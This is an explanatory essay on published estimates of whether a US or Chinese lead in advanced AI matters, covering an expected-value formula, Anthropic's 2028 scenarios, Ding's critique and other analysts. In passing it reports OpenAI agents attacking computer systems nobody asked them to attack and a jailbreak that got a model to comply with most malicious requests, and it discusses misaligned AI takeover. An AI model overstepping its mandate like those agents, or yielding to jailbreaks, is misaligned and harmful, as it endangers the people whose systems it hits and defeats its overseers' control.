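# Published estimates of how much it matters whether the United States or China leads in advanced AI

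## What an estimate of this kind measures

Companies in the United States and China build almost all of the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI). People who expect AI to become far more powerful disagree sharply about how much it matters which country leads when it does. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the American company that makes the Claude models, ranks a lead for the Chinese Communist Party (the CCP, which governs China) "among the greatest threats to a successful transition" to advanced AI. Peter McCluskey's *Beating China to ASI* (2025), a blog post, ends with "only a minor preference" for an American winner. Others expect whoever develops advanced AI first to lose control of it, which would make the winner's nationality nearly irrelevant. A few would prefer China to lead.

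The estimates differ partly because people disagree about China, America or AI, and partly because they are answering different questions. Few of them give a number for what is at stake, so comparing their conclusions requires working out the number each one implies.

The *leading nation* is the country whose developers have the most capable AI at the time that matters. *Superintelligence* (often abbreviated ASI, for artificial superintelligence) is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. AI is *misaligned* if it pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend, and *loss of control* is an outcome in which misaligned AI, rather than any human group, decides the future. *Takeover*, a broader term, is the seizure of lasting control over the world by AI systems or by a small group of people using them. If a chief executive used obedient AI to conquer the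 world, that would be a takeover but not loss of control, because a human would still decide the future.

### Leading and controlling

The United States currently leads China in AI by a matter of months. Epoch AI, a research group, keeps an index of model capability in which American developers have made every frontier model since 2023. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. CAISI, the US government's testing centre for AI, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 on nine benchmarks in spring 2026 and placed it about eight months behind the best American models.

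In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat the top American models in one evaluator's tests of front-end coding (building the part of a website that users see), which cast doubt on the earlier estimate of a six-to-twelve-month lead. In late November, Ahmed's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) put the possible gap at up to nine months, with export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training one model on another's outputs) holding Chinese developers back. The size of the lead is disputed and depends on the test, but none of these estimates is as long as decades.

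A lead of months in AI does not in itself give a country control of the world, which would require something like a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead in power large enough for a country to impose its will on all rivals. If the result were permanent, it would be *lock-in*, an arrangement of power or values that becomes practically impossible to change. A country could stay eight months ahead for twenty years and get neither. But if it held that lead in the year when AI systems take over the work of improving AI, its rivals could be unable to catch up by the end of that year. Whether eight months is a lot depends mostly on which of these outcomes one expects.

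Nuclear weapons are the usual precedent. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, notes that the Second World War would surely have gone differently if Nazi Germany, Japan or the Soviet Union had built the bomb first. It is less clear that coming second, or even fourth, made as much difference in the Cold War. The United States was the only country with the bomb for four years, but it did not come to rule the world.

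Anthropic makes a different comparison, between two scenarios for 2028. In one, the United States leads by 12 to 24 months. In the other, the two countries are near parity, with Chinese developers at or close to the frontier. Neither scenario has anyone ruling the world, and Anthropic warns that the word "race" gives a false impression of a finish line. A reader could accept the whole argument and still have no view on how good a future under permanent CCP control would be. It is a mistake to read the argument as a judgement about such a future, and also a mistake to apply a judgement about such a future, at full strength, to a lead of a few months on a benchmark.

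Estimates of this kind compare countries, but a government, a company or one person might control the decisive AI. McCluskey imagines a superintelligence loyal to a single individual and lists candidates from both countries: Xi Jinping, Donald Trump, Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek. McCluskey thinks few of them would submit to voters if they had the power to suppress any rebellion. If that is right, we can infer little about who would rule from the fact that the United States led. Comparing American constitutional democracy with the CCP therefore requires assuming that the constitution survives.

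### The formula

The *value of the future* is how good the long-run outcome is by a stated moral standard. On the scale used here, 1 is the best realistic outcome, 0 is an outcome worth nothing, and negative numbers are outcomes worse than nothing.

Now suppose that country L leads and that its lead settles matters. Either people in L keep control of their AI or they lose it. Write m for the chance that they lose it, V for the value of the future if they keep control, and A for the value if AI takes over. The expected value, which counts each outcome in proportion to its chance, is

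EV(L) = (1 − m) × V + m × A

Both m and V can differ between the two countries. A gets one value for both, on the thought that an AI with goals of its own has little reason to care which country built it. (That is an assumption, and one could drop it.)

A lead may also settle nothing. Let d be the chance that a lead becomes lasting control, and suppose that in all other cases the long-run future goes equally well whoever was ahead. The effect of leadership is then

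effect = d × [EV(United States) − EV(China)]

A positive result favours an American lead and a negative one favours a Chinese lead.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose d is 0.9 and A is 0. For the United States, m is 0.1 and V is 0.8, so the expected value is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. For China, m is 0.2 and V is 0.2, so the expected value is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The gap is 0.56, and multiplying it by d gives an effect of about 0.50. On these numbers, an American lead is worth about half the distance between a worthless future and the best realistic one.

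Almost all of the gap in expected value comes from V. If China had the American m of 0.1, its expected value would rise only from 0.16 to 0.18. If it had the American V of 0.8 and kept its own m of 0.2, its expected value would rise to 0.64 and the gap would shrink to 0.08. A difference in m, the risk of losing control, matters only in proportion to the value that would be lost.

The example also shows how much extra risk an American lead could involve and still be preferable. With China at 0.16, the two would be equal if American m rose to 0.8. If China's V were 0.6 instead, they would be equal at an American m of 0.4. Anyone who sets China's V at 0.2 is therefore committed, perhaps without noticing, to preferring a very dangerous American project to a fairly safe Chinese one.

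The chance d matters just as much. Lowering it from 0.9 to 0.1, with everything else unchanged, reduces the effect from 0.50 to about 0.06. Someone with the most pessimistic view of the CCP can therefore still get a small estimate if they doubt that leads turn into lasting control.

The same arithmetic applies to the other comparisons. If nobody knows who inside a country would end up in charge, V is an average over the candidates. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an American lead is equally likely to produce a working democracy worth 0.8 or a lone ruler worth 0.2. V is then 0.5, the American expected value is 0.45, and the effect drops to about 0.26.

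The difference between a clear American lead and near parity depends on how much the chance of a Chinese lead at the critical time changes. If that chance is 5% with a clear American lead and 40% near parity, the difference between the scenarios is 0.35 × 0.50, or about 0.18, much less than the full effect. This calculation assumes that m is the same in both scenarios, which is doubtful. Anthropic argues that close competition would push companies in both countries to release models faster and with less testing.

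The formula resembles one from Forethought, a research organisation that studies how the arrival of advanced AI could go well or badly. Forethought's *Supplement* (2025) approximates the expected value of the future as S × F. S (surviving) is the chance of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, and F (flourishing) is the expected value of the future given survival. Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, a shorter piece for general readers, counts anything that soon locks in a future of near-zero value as non-survival, including disempowerment by a valueless superintelligence. V corresponds to F, and 1 − m corresponds to only part of S, because S also covers catastrophes unrelated to AI.

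S × F omits A because it treats a failed future as worth zero. Forethought concedes that, from many perspectives, a misaligned takeover is very unlikely to be worth exactly nothing. The AI might create something of value, or it might do worse than nothing by filling space with worthless structures and crowding out aliens who would have made better use of it. In the invented example, A has little effect because it changes the gap only through the difference between the two values of m, which is small. Setting A to 0.3 lowers the gap from 0.56 to 0.53, and setting it to −1 raises it to 0.66. A matters more when one country is far more likely than the other to lose control.

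### Differences and ratios

In the example an American lead has 4.5 times the expected value of a Chinese one. That sounds like another way of putting the gap of 0.56, and it is not. Compare three pairs of expected values, the first from the example and the other two invented for contrast:

| Case | United States | China | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 0.72 | 0.16 | 0.56 | 4.5 |
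| Both futures poor | 0.009 | 0.002 | 0.007 | 4.5 |
| Both futures good | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 1.2 |

Judged by ratios alone, which country leads seems to matter as much when both futures are poor as it does in the example, and hardly at all when both are good. The differences rank the cases in another order. When both futures are poor, humanity misses more than 99% of what it could have had whichever country leads, so even a 4.5-fold improvement adds little. A 19% improvement between two good futures adds about twenty times as much.

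Both futures could plausibly be poor. Forethought treats anything from 0.5 down to 0.01 as a reasonable estimate of F, and leans towards the lower end. The top of its scale is the best feasible future, which sits at the 99.99th percentile of a person's own probability distribution over how good things could get. Measured against that, a rich and free world much like today's might score a few hundredths. If V for the United States is 0.05, A is zero and China's V is no lower than zero, the effect of leadership cannot exceed 0.05.

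A more fundamental problem with ratios is that they depend on an arbitrary zero point. Forethought notes that, for someone who maximises expected value, value is unique only up to a positive affine transformation, so stretching the scale or moving its zero point changes no decision. Similarly, 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C, as converting to Fahrenheit shows (68°F and 50°F). Adding 1 to every value in the example changes the expected values to 1.72 and 1.16. The difference is still 0.56, but the ratio falls from 4.5 to about 1.5. If one of the values is negative, the ratio is meaningless.

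Shifting the zero point doesn't change the difference, but changing the size of the unit does. A figure of 0.50 is therefore meaningful only if the author says which outcomes count as 0 and 1. For example, an author who sets 1 at a decent international project instead of the best realistic future will get larger numbers from the same beliefs.

Neither figure is enough on its own for a government to decide what to do. The government would also need to estimate how much a given policy changes the chance of leading, and the policy's downsides, including any rise in m from hurrying. These downsides can leave a country worse off than if neither country had raced, even if it leads.

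### What the formula omits

War is the largest omission. A country that believes superintelligence would give its rival a decisive strategic advantage has a reason to attack before that happens, and the same belief makes winning look so valuable. It is hard to say whether a large lead makes war more or less likely, since a country far behind may see that it cannot win and give up, or it may grow desperate. An estimate could include war as a third outcome with its own probability and value, but that probability would depend on how close the competition is as well as on who leads, so a single number for each country cannot represent it.

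The formula also treats shared control crudely. It allows for only two outcomes, one in which the leader controls the future and one in which the lead makes no difference. Several projects might reach superintelligence at about the same level, in which case, as McCluskey points out, being first brings no lasting advantage. The two governments might also agree to divide the future, perhaps with a bigger share for the leader. Or the leading country might never control anyone but still shape the rules and habits that others adopt, which is much of what Anthropic hopes for from an American lead. The formula puts all of these cases under 1 − d, where it counts the effect of leadership as zero.

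Loss of control creates a different problem for d. A country could be three months ahead, have no prospect of dominating its rivals, and still be the one whose AI escapes and takes over. Who led would then have mattered a great deal, even though no country gained lasting control. If this is likely, multiplying the whole gap by d understates the effect of leadership.

The last omission is disagreement about what is good. V depends on a moral standard, so people who forecast the same events can score them differently. A person who cares only about welfare might give 0.6 to a future under the CCP in which nearly everyone is healthy, rich and content, but nobody can change the government. Another, who thinks self-government matters in itself, might give it 0.2. If they accept all the other invented numbers above, the effect of leadership is about 0.22 for the first and 0.50 for the second, and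 no further fact about AI or China would resolve this difference.

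## Anthropic's 2028 scenarios: the case that leadership matters greatly

Anthropic published *2028* on 14 May 2026, while Donald Trump was visiting China and Congress was debating AI export controls. The timing was no coincidence, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*. In the paper, Anthropic openly urges the US government to stop Chinese developers from smuggling American chips or renting them in foreign data centres, to crack down on distillation, and to promote American AI abroad. Its two scenarios describe 2028 with and without those policies.

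### Two versions of 2028

With the policies in place, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's in 2028, and the lead is growing. American AI runs much of the world economy, democracies use it to fix weaknesses in their computer systems, and the size of the lead deters aggression. Beijing has more reason to bargain over AI safety and trade because it is so far behind.

In the scenario without them, Chinese models are only a few months behind American models, and Chinese companies and the state put AI to use faster. The Chinese army's hackers get into critical infrastructure in most countries. Huawei and Alibaba sell cheap, adequate AI from data centres across poorer countries, which gives Beijing influence there.

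Anthropic thinks chips make a US lead of one to two years possible. It cites an analysis in which Huawei produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let the CCP catch up.

The paper divides the competition into four fronts: intelligence (who has the most capable models), domestic adoption, global distribution, and resilience (who stays politically stable through the economic upheaval). Anthropic thinks intelligence matters most, but that a country slightly behind on models could still come out ahead by using them better and selling them more widely. It calls resilience important but says little about it.

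In the bad scenario, American models stay a few months ahead of China's, although Anthropic warns in the introduction of China "even overtaking America". That lead is close to today's gap of about seven months, so the paper mostly compares a very large American lead with something like today's lead plus faster Chinese adoption. Anthropic puts no number on the difference but argues that it is large, based on four claims of uneven strength.

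### Who writes the rules

Anthropic's broadest claim is that the political system where the most advanced AI is built will shape the rules and norms for how everyone uses it. The paper offers little evidence for this beyond China's exports of surveillance technology, which Anthropic says have helped autocrats elsewhere stifle dissent.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who studies how technologies spread, criticized the claim about two weeks later in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. Ding also worries about AI surveillance, but thinks it is a big leap from China keeping pace in AI to repression becoming entrenched around the world. Ding calls that leap technological determinism, the assumption that a technology determines how societies use it, and compares it to the old belief that the internet would spread democracy. The internet did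 not liberate China, Russia or Iran, and by the same reasoning, Chinese technology should not make a government repressive if it wasn't already inclined that way.

Ding also objects that Anthropic allows only two futures, a democratic one and an authoritarian one, each with its own complete set of AI technology. Real products mix the two. Perplexity, an American startup, lets subscribers use Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and it used to offer a version of DeepSeek's R1 with further training to remove the censorship. If an American company can remove the censorship from a Chinese model, the politics of the model's original builder can't determine much about the products built on it.

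But Perplexity could do that only because DeepSeek had released the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic notes that Chinese labs now seem to be keeping their best models to themselves, and a customer who rents a closed model from a Huawei data centre can't retrain it. The comparison with the internet is also limited, because governments still had to employ people to censor the internet.

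### Repression without enforcers

Authoritarian rulers have always needed police, soldiers and informers to watch and arrest people, and these helpers must be paid and can leak, desert or refuse to shoot. Anthropic argues that needing them has limited how far authoritarian rule can reach, and that powerful AI may end that need. Its example is Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies use facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications to repress people on a scale that human enforcers could not manage alone. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that an automated drone army could obey unlawful orders that trained humans would be more likely to object to.

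Of the paper's arguments, this one matters most for the long-run future, because it gives a reason to think that a bad government could last. Regimes have fallen when their soldiers would not fire on a crowd. If regimes can no longer fall this way, a future under an autocracy is worse and harder to escape.

Repression within China is a weaker argument for the importance of leading. The CCP does not need the world's best AI to automate repression at home. Even in Anthropic's good scenario, China has the equivalent of America's 2028 models by 2029 or 2030, and its police would probably find them good enough. A two-year American lead would then delay automated repression in China by about two years, unless the United States used the lead to change how China is governed or to cut off its chips permanently. Amodei has acknowledged that the Chinese people are the most likely to suffer, yet an American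 lead does the least for them. To show that leadership matters greatly to everyone else, Anthropic would have to show that China would export repression or dominate other countries by force.

Any government, including the American one, could do without its enforcers. Amodei accepts this, and in June he proposed banning the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons and wrote that neither governments nor companies could safely have full charge of AI. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes an earlier essay in which he ranked AI companies as the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments. None of these concerns appear in the good scenario of *2028*, in which democratic values shape the leading systems. A fair estimate of V for the United States would include some chance that an American president or company does what Anthropic fears the CCP would do.

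### Weeks or decades

Anthropic expects frontier AI to change the military balance quickly. Once a model can select targets, find software flaws or coordinate a swarm of drones, the government that controls it can field that ability "in weeks, not years". The Chinese army already buys commercial systems, including DeepSeek models that coordinate unmanned vehicles. A lead in AI would also speed up research on chips, biotechnology and materials, extending the lead to other military technology.

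The paper's most concrete example is Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic released to selected partners in April 2026. It can find software vulnerabilities and chain them into an attack without human help. Firefox's developers used it to fix more security bugs in one month than they had in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the CCP could have used it against American infrastructure before anyone else had it.

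Ding responds that general-purpose technologies (those, like electricity, used across a whole economy) have taken a long time to spread, as Ding found in a book on more than ten of them. Electricity changed armies over decades, mainly through communications, transport and logistics rather than striking new weapons. Anthropic's source for "weeks" is a discussion of the war in Ukraine, where the development cycle for military technology has shrunk to weeks, but Ding thinks people have overhyped AI's role in drones there. Ding also does not accept that China would adopt AI faster. Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate, and in a forthcoming paper Ding finds that China lags well behind the United States in sharing technology between civilian industry and the military.

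Ding partly concedes the point about Mythos, because Chinese rules on reporting software vulnerabilities might require a lab to share such a model's discoveries with the state, although the rules are ambiguous. But Ding doubts that AI helps attackers more than defenders, and the Firefox figures do concern defence.

The dispute over speed matters for policy. If AI takes ten years or more to alter national power, the side effects of export controls have time to develop, as China builds its own advanced chip industry and supply chains move out of American reach.

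One reader commented under Ding's post that Ding does not take seriously the chance of massive improvement on a short timeline and, apart from one sentence, dismisses recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Ding does offer one piece of evidence, the experience of three engineers at OpenAI who built a software product without writing any code by hand. For a time, they had to spend every Friday cleaning up bad AI output. Ding reasons that if a team of three needed that much adjustment, a whole army or economy will need far more.

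The reader's argument is stronger than Ding's. Electricity spread slowly because people had to reorganise their factories and armies around it, whereas sufficiently capable AI could do much of the reorganising itself. Events since May also count against Ding. By September, Amodei reported that AI had advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mostly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. Ding's joke that transformative AI is always two years away is a little unfair, too. Amodei predicted in January 2025 that it would arrive in 2026 or 2027, which is compatible with *2028*, because the paper describes a year by which Anthropic expects it to have already arrived.

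Part of Ding's objection still holds, because a military can copy a cyberattack onto new machines at once but can't do that with a drone. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) lists what a drone force requires besides a good model: minerals, components, factories, energy, trained units and a way of moving them to the fighting. "Weeks" is plausible for software but much less so for these other requirements, at least until AI runs the factories. Even where the technology moves that fast, security analysts disagree about whether getting it first is decisive.

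### Racing and safety

Anthropic also claims that a close race makes everyone less safe. It could push companies to test less and make governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Anthropic adds that China is most likely to engage productively on safety when the United States is far ahead.

The evidence concerns what Chinese developers do:

- As of 2025, only 3 of 13 top Chinese labs had published any results of safety evaluations. None had disclosed tests of whether their models help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
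- CAISI found that DeepSeek's R1-0528, a model from May 2025, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique (a way of getting round a model's safeguards). The figure for American reference models was 8%.
- An independent assessment published in April 2026 found that Kimi K2.5 failed to refuse weapons-related requests far more often than American frontier models did.

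Chinese labs also often release their models' weights, and anyone who has the weights can remove whatever safeguards exist.

This is good evidence that Chinese developers have done less to prevent misuse, but weaker evidence about loss of control. A jailbroken model that explains how to make a weapon is doing what its user wants, so its failure doesn't directly indicate a high m. A lab that neglects one danger may well neglect the other, but that is an inference, and some writers expect China to be the more cautious country. Labs may also run tests that they don't publish.

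A larger gap in the argument is that the figures compare China with the United States, while the claim is about how close the race is. Nothing in the list measures whether American companies test less when Chinese companies catch up.

Ding is not convinced that a large American lead is safer, and cites a formal model of an AI race by Armstrong and colleagues. In that model, when each team knows only its own progress, adding teams makes the outcome worse at low levels of capability and better at higher ones. That result concerns the number of teams, not the size of the leader's margin, so it supports Ding only loosely. Ding's stronger objection is that tighter chip controls will make China less willing to cooperate on safety, and that an agreement might one day depend on chips that help each country check what the other is doing. Ding allows that the controls might still be worth it, but wants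 Anthropic to admit this drawback.

Amodei's own account of the industry raises a further difficulty. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage from November 2026 in which Amodei writes that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. They would be in a neck-and-neck race with one another even if China were ten years behind. A lead over China would not make them slow down by themselves, though it would make it easier for Congress to slow them all down at once.

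### What the scenarios could be worth

The formula can be used to calculate the number that Anthropic leaves out, but only from invented inputs. The earlier example assumed that the chance of a Chinese lead was 5% in the good scenario and 40% in the bad one, and that each country's m was the same in both scenarios. With those inputs, the good scenario had an advantage of about 0.18.

Anthropic's claim about racing means that m should be higher in the bad scenario. Suppose that a close race adds 0.1 to each country's m, which takes the American figure from 0.1 to 0.2 and the Chinese from 0.2 to 0.3. The American expected value falls from 0.72 to 0.64 and the Chinese from 0.16 to 0.14. Then

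good scenario = 0.95 × 0.72 + 0.05 × 0.16 ≈ 0.69

bad scenario = 0.60 × 0.64 + 0.40 × 0.14 = 0.44

The difference is 0.25, and multiplying it by a d of 0.9 gives about 0.23. Changing one assumption at a time shows which of Anthropic's claims the result depends on.

| Assumptions | Advantage of the good scenario |
|---|---|
| As above | 0.23 |
| A close race does not raise m | 0.18 |
| A future under Chinese control is as good as one under American control (V = 0.8 for both) | 0.10 |
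| A lead rarely becomes lasting control (d = 0.1) | 0.03 |

In the third row, somebody who thinks neither government is better than the other still gets 0.10, mostly because hurrying adds risk. The case for avoiding a close race is therefore partly independent of the case against the CCP, although a reader of *2028* could easily miss this. It also supports any arrangement that ends the race, including an agreement with China.

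The last row is the most troubling for Anthropic's case. Its statement that the competition has no finish line, only an "ongoing contest for advantage", suggests a low d. But Anthropic also expects an advantage in computing power to compound, as AI helps to build its own successors, into "a durable lead in AI itself". The stakes for the long-run future are very high only if the lead is durable. If the contest stays open, Anthropic can still argue that years of Chinese influence over trade, security and the rules for AI would do serious harm, though on a more ordinary scale.

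### Anthropic's interest

Anthropic would profit from the policies it recommends. Chinese developers sell cheaper alternatives to its models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three of them, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of copying from Claude by generating more than 16 million exchanges through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts, The Decoder reported. If the US government promoted American AI abroad, Anthropic would gain some of the new customers.

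Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and filed draft paperwork in early June, within weeks of publishing *2028*, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that by September Anthropic was winning the commercial race and boasting of a total market worth $30 trillion, while its chief executive proposed rules for the whole industry.

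But the company has also turned away business. In September 2025 it barred customers anywhere in the world whose majority owners are headquartered in China or another restricted region, and Chhabra told the Senate that no other frontier developer had done so. A commercial interest doesn't make an argument wrong, but it is a reason to trust CAISI's test results more than the claims that Anthropic merely asserts, such as the one about who writes the rules. Ding adds that many of the people best able to criticise the paper now work for Anthropic or hope to.

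### Amodei before and after the paper

Amodei had been making this case in public for well over a year. In January 2025, he and Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, called for strong export controls in *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage*, published in The Wall Street Journal. Later that month, Amodei's *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* described two scenarios for 2026–2027. If China obtained millions of chips, the world would be bipolar, with the United States and China both running what he calls "countries of geniuses in a datacenter". If it didn't, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, at least for a time.

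Amodei did not expect a bipolar world to stay balanced. He thought China could direct more talent and money to military uses, and that its industrial base could help it take a commanding lead in everything. In the unipolar world, a temporary American lead might become durable because AI helps to make better AI. This argument comes much closer than *2028* to saying that the winner gains a decisive strategic advantage. Amodei added that the goal was to keep authoritarian countries from military dominance, not to deny them advances in science and medicine.

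Amodei's language grew stronger in January 2026. He said in an interview at Davos that selling advanced chips to China was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, published the same month, he called China the country most likely to overtake the United States in AI and wrote that "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me". According to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI’s fast-coming changes*, he also wanted democracies to move fast enough to outpace autocracies and carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. Those two aims conflict, and he has tried to satisfy both in much of his writing since.

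The June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, suggests that a country three years behind in AI could be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. Three years is longer than the 12-to-24-month lead Anthropic hopes for and several times the present gap. The essay also proposes a coalition of democracies that would share chips among themselves and deny them to adversaries. Other countries could join by meeting the coalition's standards, and ideally the whole world eventually would, so Amodei does not aim to exclude China permanently.

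In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for the industry to slow down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei proposed independent evaluators inside each company, then limits agreed among democracies, and finally coordination with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible".

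Amodei did not change his position on China, though. Bauschard reports his condition that democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead, and quotes him agreeing with Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. (In June, Bessent had called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI, according to Seth (2026), in *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*.) Amodei's reasons were that Chinese projects would run alignment risks that American companies "are carefully preventing", and that if those projects avoided the risks, they could dominate democracies militarily.

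Amodei considers in turn the possibilities that AI escapes human control and that it obeys the Chinese state, so Bauschard is not quite fair to call this a contradiction. The weaker part of Amodei's argument is the phrase "carefully preventing". The incident that alarmed him happened at an American company, and he says similar but less severe incidents had occurred across the industry, including at Anthropic. By his own account, then, American m is not small, and he gives little reason to think Chinese m is much higher.

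According to an account from Fudan University in Shanghai, Anthropic held in June that a pause by one lab would achieve little, and that a useful pause would need verified participation by labs in several countries. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, from late November, Amodei (2026) rejected stopping or pausing AI development, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. He also supported coordination with China on safety, welcomed a new hotline for the US and Chinese governments to report AI incidents, and wanted to keep the export controls.

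In the pacing essays, Amodei still wants an American lead, but he has added a reason for it. In 2025 he valued the lead mainly as protection against Chinese military power. Now he also wants to use it to allow more time for safety work. In September he wrote that an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk of disaster. *2028* proposes a lead of the same length. In November he wrote that the actual lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. The United States would therefore have to widen its lead or reach an agreement with China before it could slow down for as long as he thinks useful.

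Lifland (2026) replied the next day for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. He argued that even two years would be too short, because making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and so probably an international agreement. The group favors pausing AI research as soon as possible, trying very hard to negotiate with China, and resuming only if the talks fail and the CCP seems determined to race. In that case, it favors going as slowly as possible without losing.

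## National security analysts on whether coming first is decisive

Anthropic writes about both a contest with no finish line and a durable lead. These are different forecasts, and analysts have argued since at least 2023 about which is right. Few of them want the CCP to lead, even among those who think the race is a mistake. They disagree mostly about d, the chance that a lead becomes lasting control.

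### The case that two years is enough

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the book-length essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. Parts of it are out of date, such as its ranking of the best Chinese models with those of second-tier American companies, but it sets out step by step the case that it matters a great deal which country leads.

In his chapter on China, *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner starts from the idea that superintelligence would amount to billions of automated scientists and engineers working day and night, who could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. Each year of lead would be worth ten years or more of ordinary progress. A lead of two or three years would match the 20-to-30-year technology gap he sees between the American-led coalition and Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. The armies were similar in size,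 but the coalition won the ground war in 100 hours, losing 31 tanks while Iraq lost more than 3,000.

Aschenbrenner compares a lead in AI to the technological advantage the US-led coalition had over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. Unlike Iraq, China has nuclear weapons, but he argues that better sensors could find submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of mouse-sized drones could sabotage them, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. If AI improves itself very quickly, he thinks a lead of a few months might be decisive.

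The Gulf War is a weaker guide than he suggests. The coalition had spent decades building weapons and training crews, whereas a country two years ahead in research would still have to manufacture its designs. He expects robot factories to fill that gap, so his argument holds only if AI automates industry as well as science. To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker must also find nearly every submarine, since a single one left could destroy several cities. The coalition's victory also did not bring lasting control, since Saddam Hussein ruled Iraq for another twelve years.

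An OpenAI paper on international security considers a similar speed-up in undersea sensing. If AI made research in that field ten times faster by 2030, then before the last of America's planned Columbia-class missile submarines went on its first deployment, the science would be fifty years beyond the level expected when that submarine retires. That would be alarming for deterrence, but the advance would take about a decade, and a rival a year or two behind would be doing the same research.

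Aschenbrenner is less certain about the Chinese government than about the technology. He cites the camps for Uyghurs and the repression in Hong Kong, but says he does not know the CCP's intentions and that it might leave other countries alone. He favours democracy because he does not know what the right values are and wants a system that can correct its mistakes, whereas no one could correct a dictator with an obedient robot army.

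He imagines a much milder American victory. Once it was clear that the United States would win, it would share the peaceful benefits and promise not to interfere in China's affairs, in return for rules against the spread of superintelligence. The CCP would presumably go on ruling more than a billion people, and anyone using his argument to estimate V for the United States should take that into account.

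He also expected that unless the companies tightened their security, China would steal American algorithms or entire models, and the American lead would not last. The very rapid progress that would make a lead of months decisive would also make AI harder to control. He wanted a two-year lead partly so that the United States could spend six months of it on safety and still be ahead.

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, reached a similar conclusion from very different premises. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (June 2023), he wrote that "the single greatest risk of AI is that China wins global AI dominance" and the West does not. He argued that the CCP uses AI to control China's population and would spread its system wherever it builds 5G networks, lends money for infrastructure or supplies apps such as TikTok. Fortune (2023) reported that he closed with "We win, they lose".

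But Andreessen also thinks AI is about as likely as a toaster to decide to kill people (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2023), which puts m near zero. Because he dismisses most of the other dangers, he could rank Chinese dominance as the "greatest" without thinking it is very large.

### Races with and without a finish line

In *AI Race*, an article for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Prasad and Welch distinguish definite races from indefinite ones. A definite race, such as a marathon, has a finish line, the order before the line does not matter, and the result is permanent. An indefinite race has no finish line, the order matters throughout, and today's loser can win later. Their example is the naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War, in which either country could answer a new battleship by building two.

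If AI is a definite race, d is close to 1, and it hardly matters who is ahead this year. If AI is an indefinite race, d is close to 0, but falling behind could be dangerous at any time.

Prasad and Welch classify the AI competition as indefinite and conclude that the United States must stay ahead of China throughout. They fear that if China caught up but did not expect to keep up, Xi Jinping might see a last chance to take Taiwan. Japan's leaders felt the same pressure to act before it was too late in 1941, when they attacked the United States because they expected to become more dependent on it.

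That example counts against their conclusion, because Japan expected its position to get worse, and a growing American lead in AI would put China in the same situation. Aschenbrenner also warns that a rival could attack the leader's data centres before the leader's advantage becomes irreversible.

Prasad and Welch also warn that if China developed economically transformative AI first, the gap in GDP could grow exponentially. The country that fell behind might never recover, in which case the race would have a definite winner after all.

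### The nuclear comparison

Sam Roggeveen of the Lowy Institute approaches the question through the history of the atomic bomb, where coming first mattered greatly in 1945 but coming second mattered much less in the Cold War. He asks whether AI is a weapon that surpasses even the bomb, and whether the United States and China are in a struggle for survival, as the powers of the Second World War were, or in a long contest for advantage.

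The value of d depends partly on what the leading country is willing to do, which no benchmark measures. The United States had the atomic bomb in both 1945 and 1948, but in 1945 it was already fighting a total war and was willing to use it.

Roggeveen quotes Dan Wang, a writer on Chinese technology, who doubts that anyone will gain a decisive strategic advantage. Chinese developers are behind, but not by years, so Wang expects them to follow closely if an American company builds superintelligence. Unless the advantage is decisive immediately, the United States might lose its monopoly, as it did with the atomic bomb. Wang still wants the United States to come out ahead, by building more power stations, reviving its factories and getting companies to use AI well.

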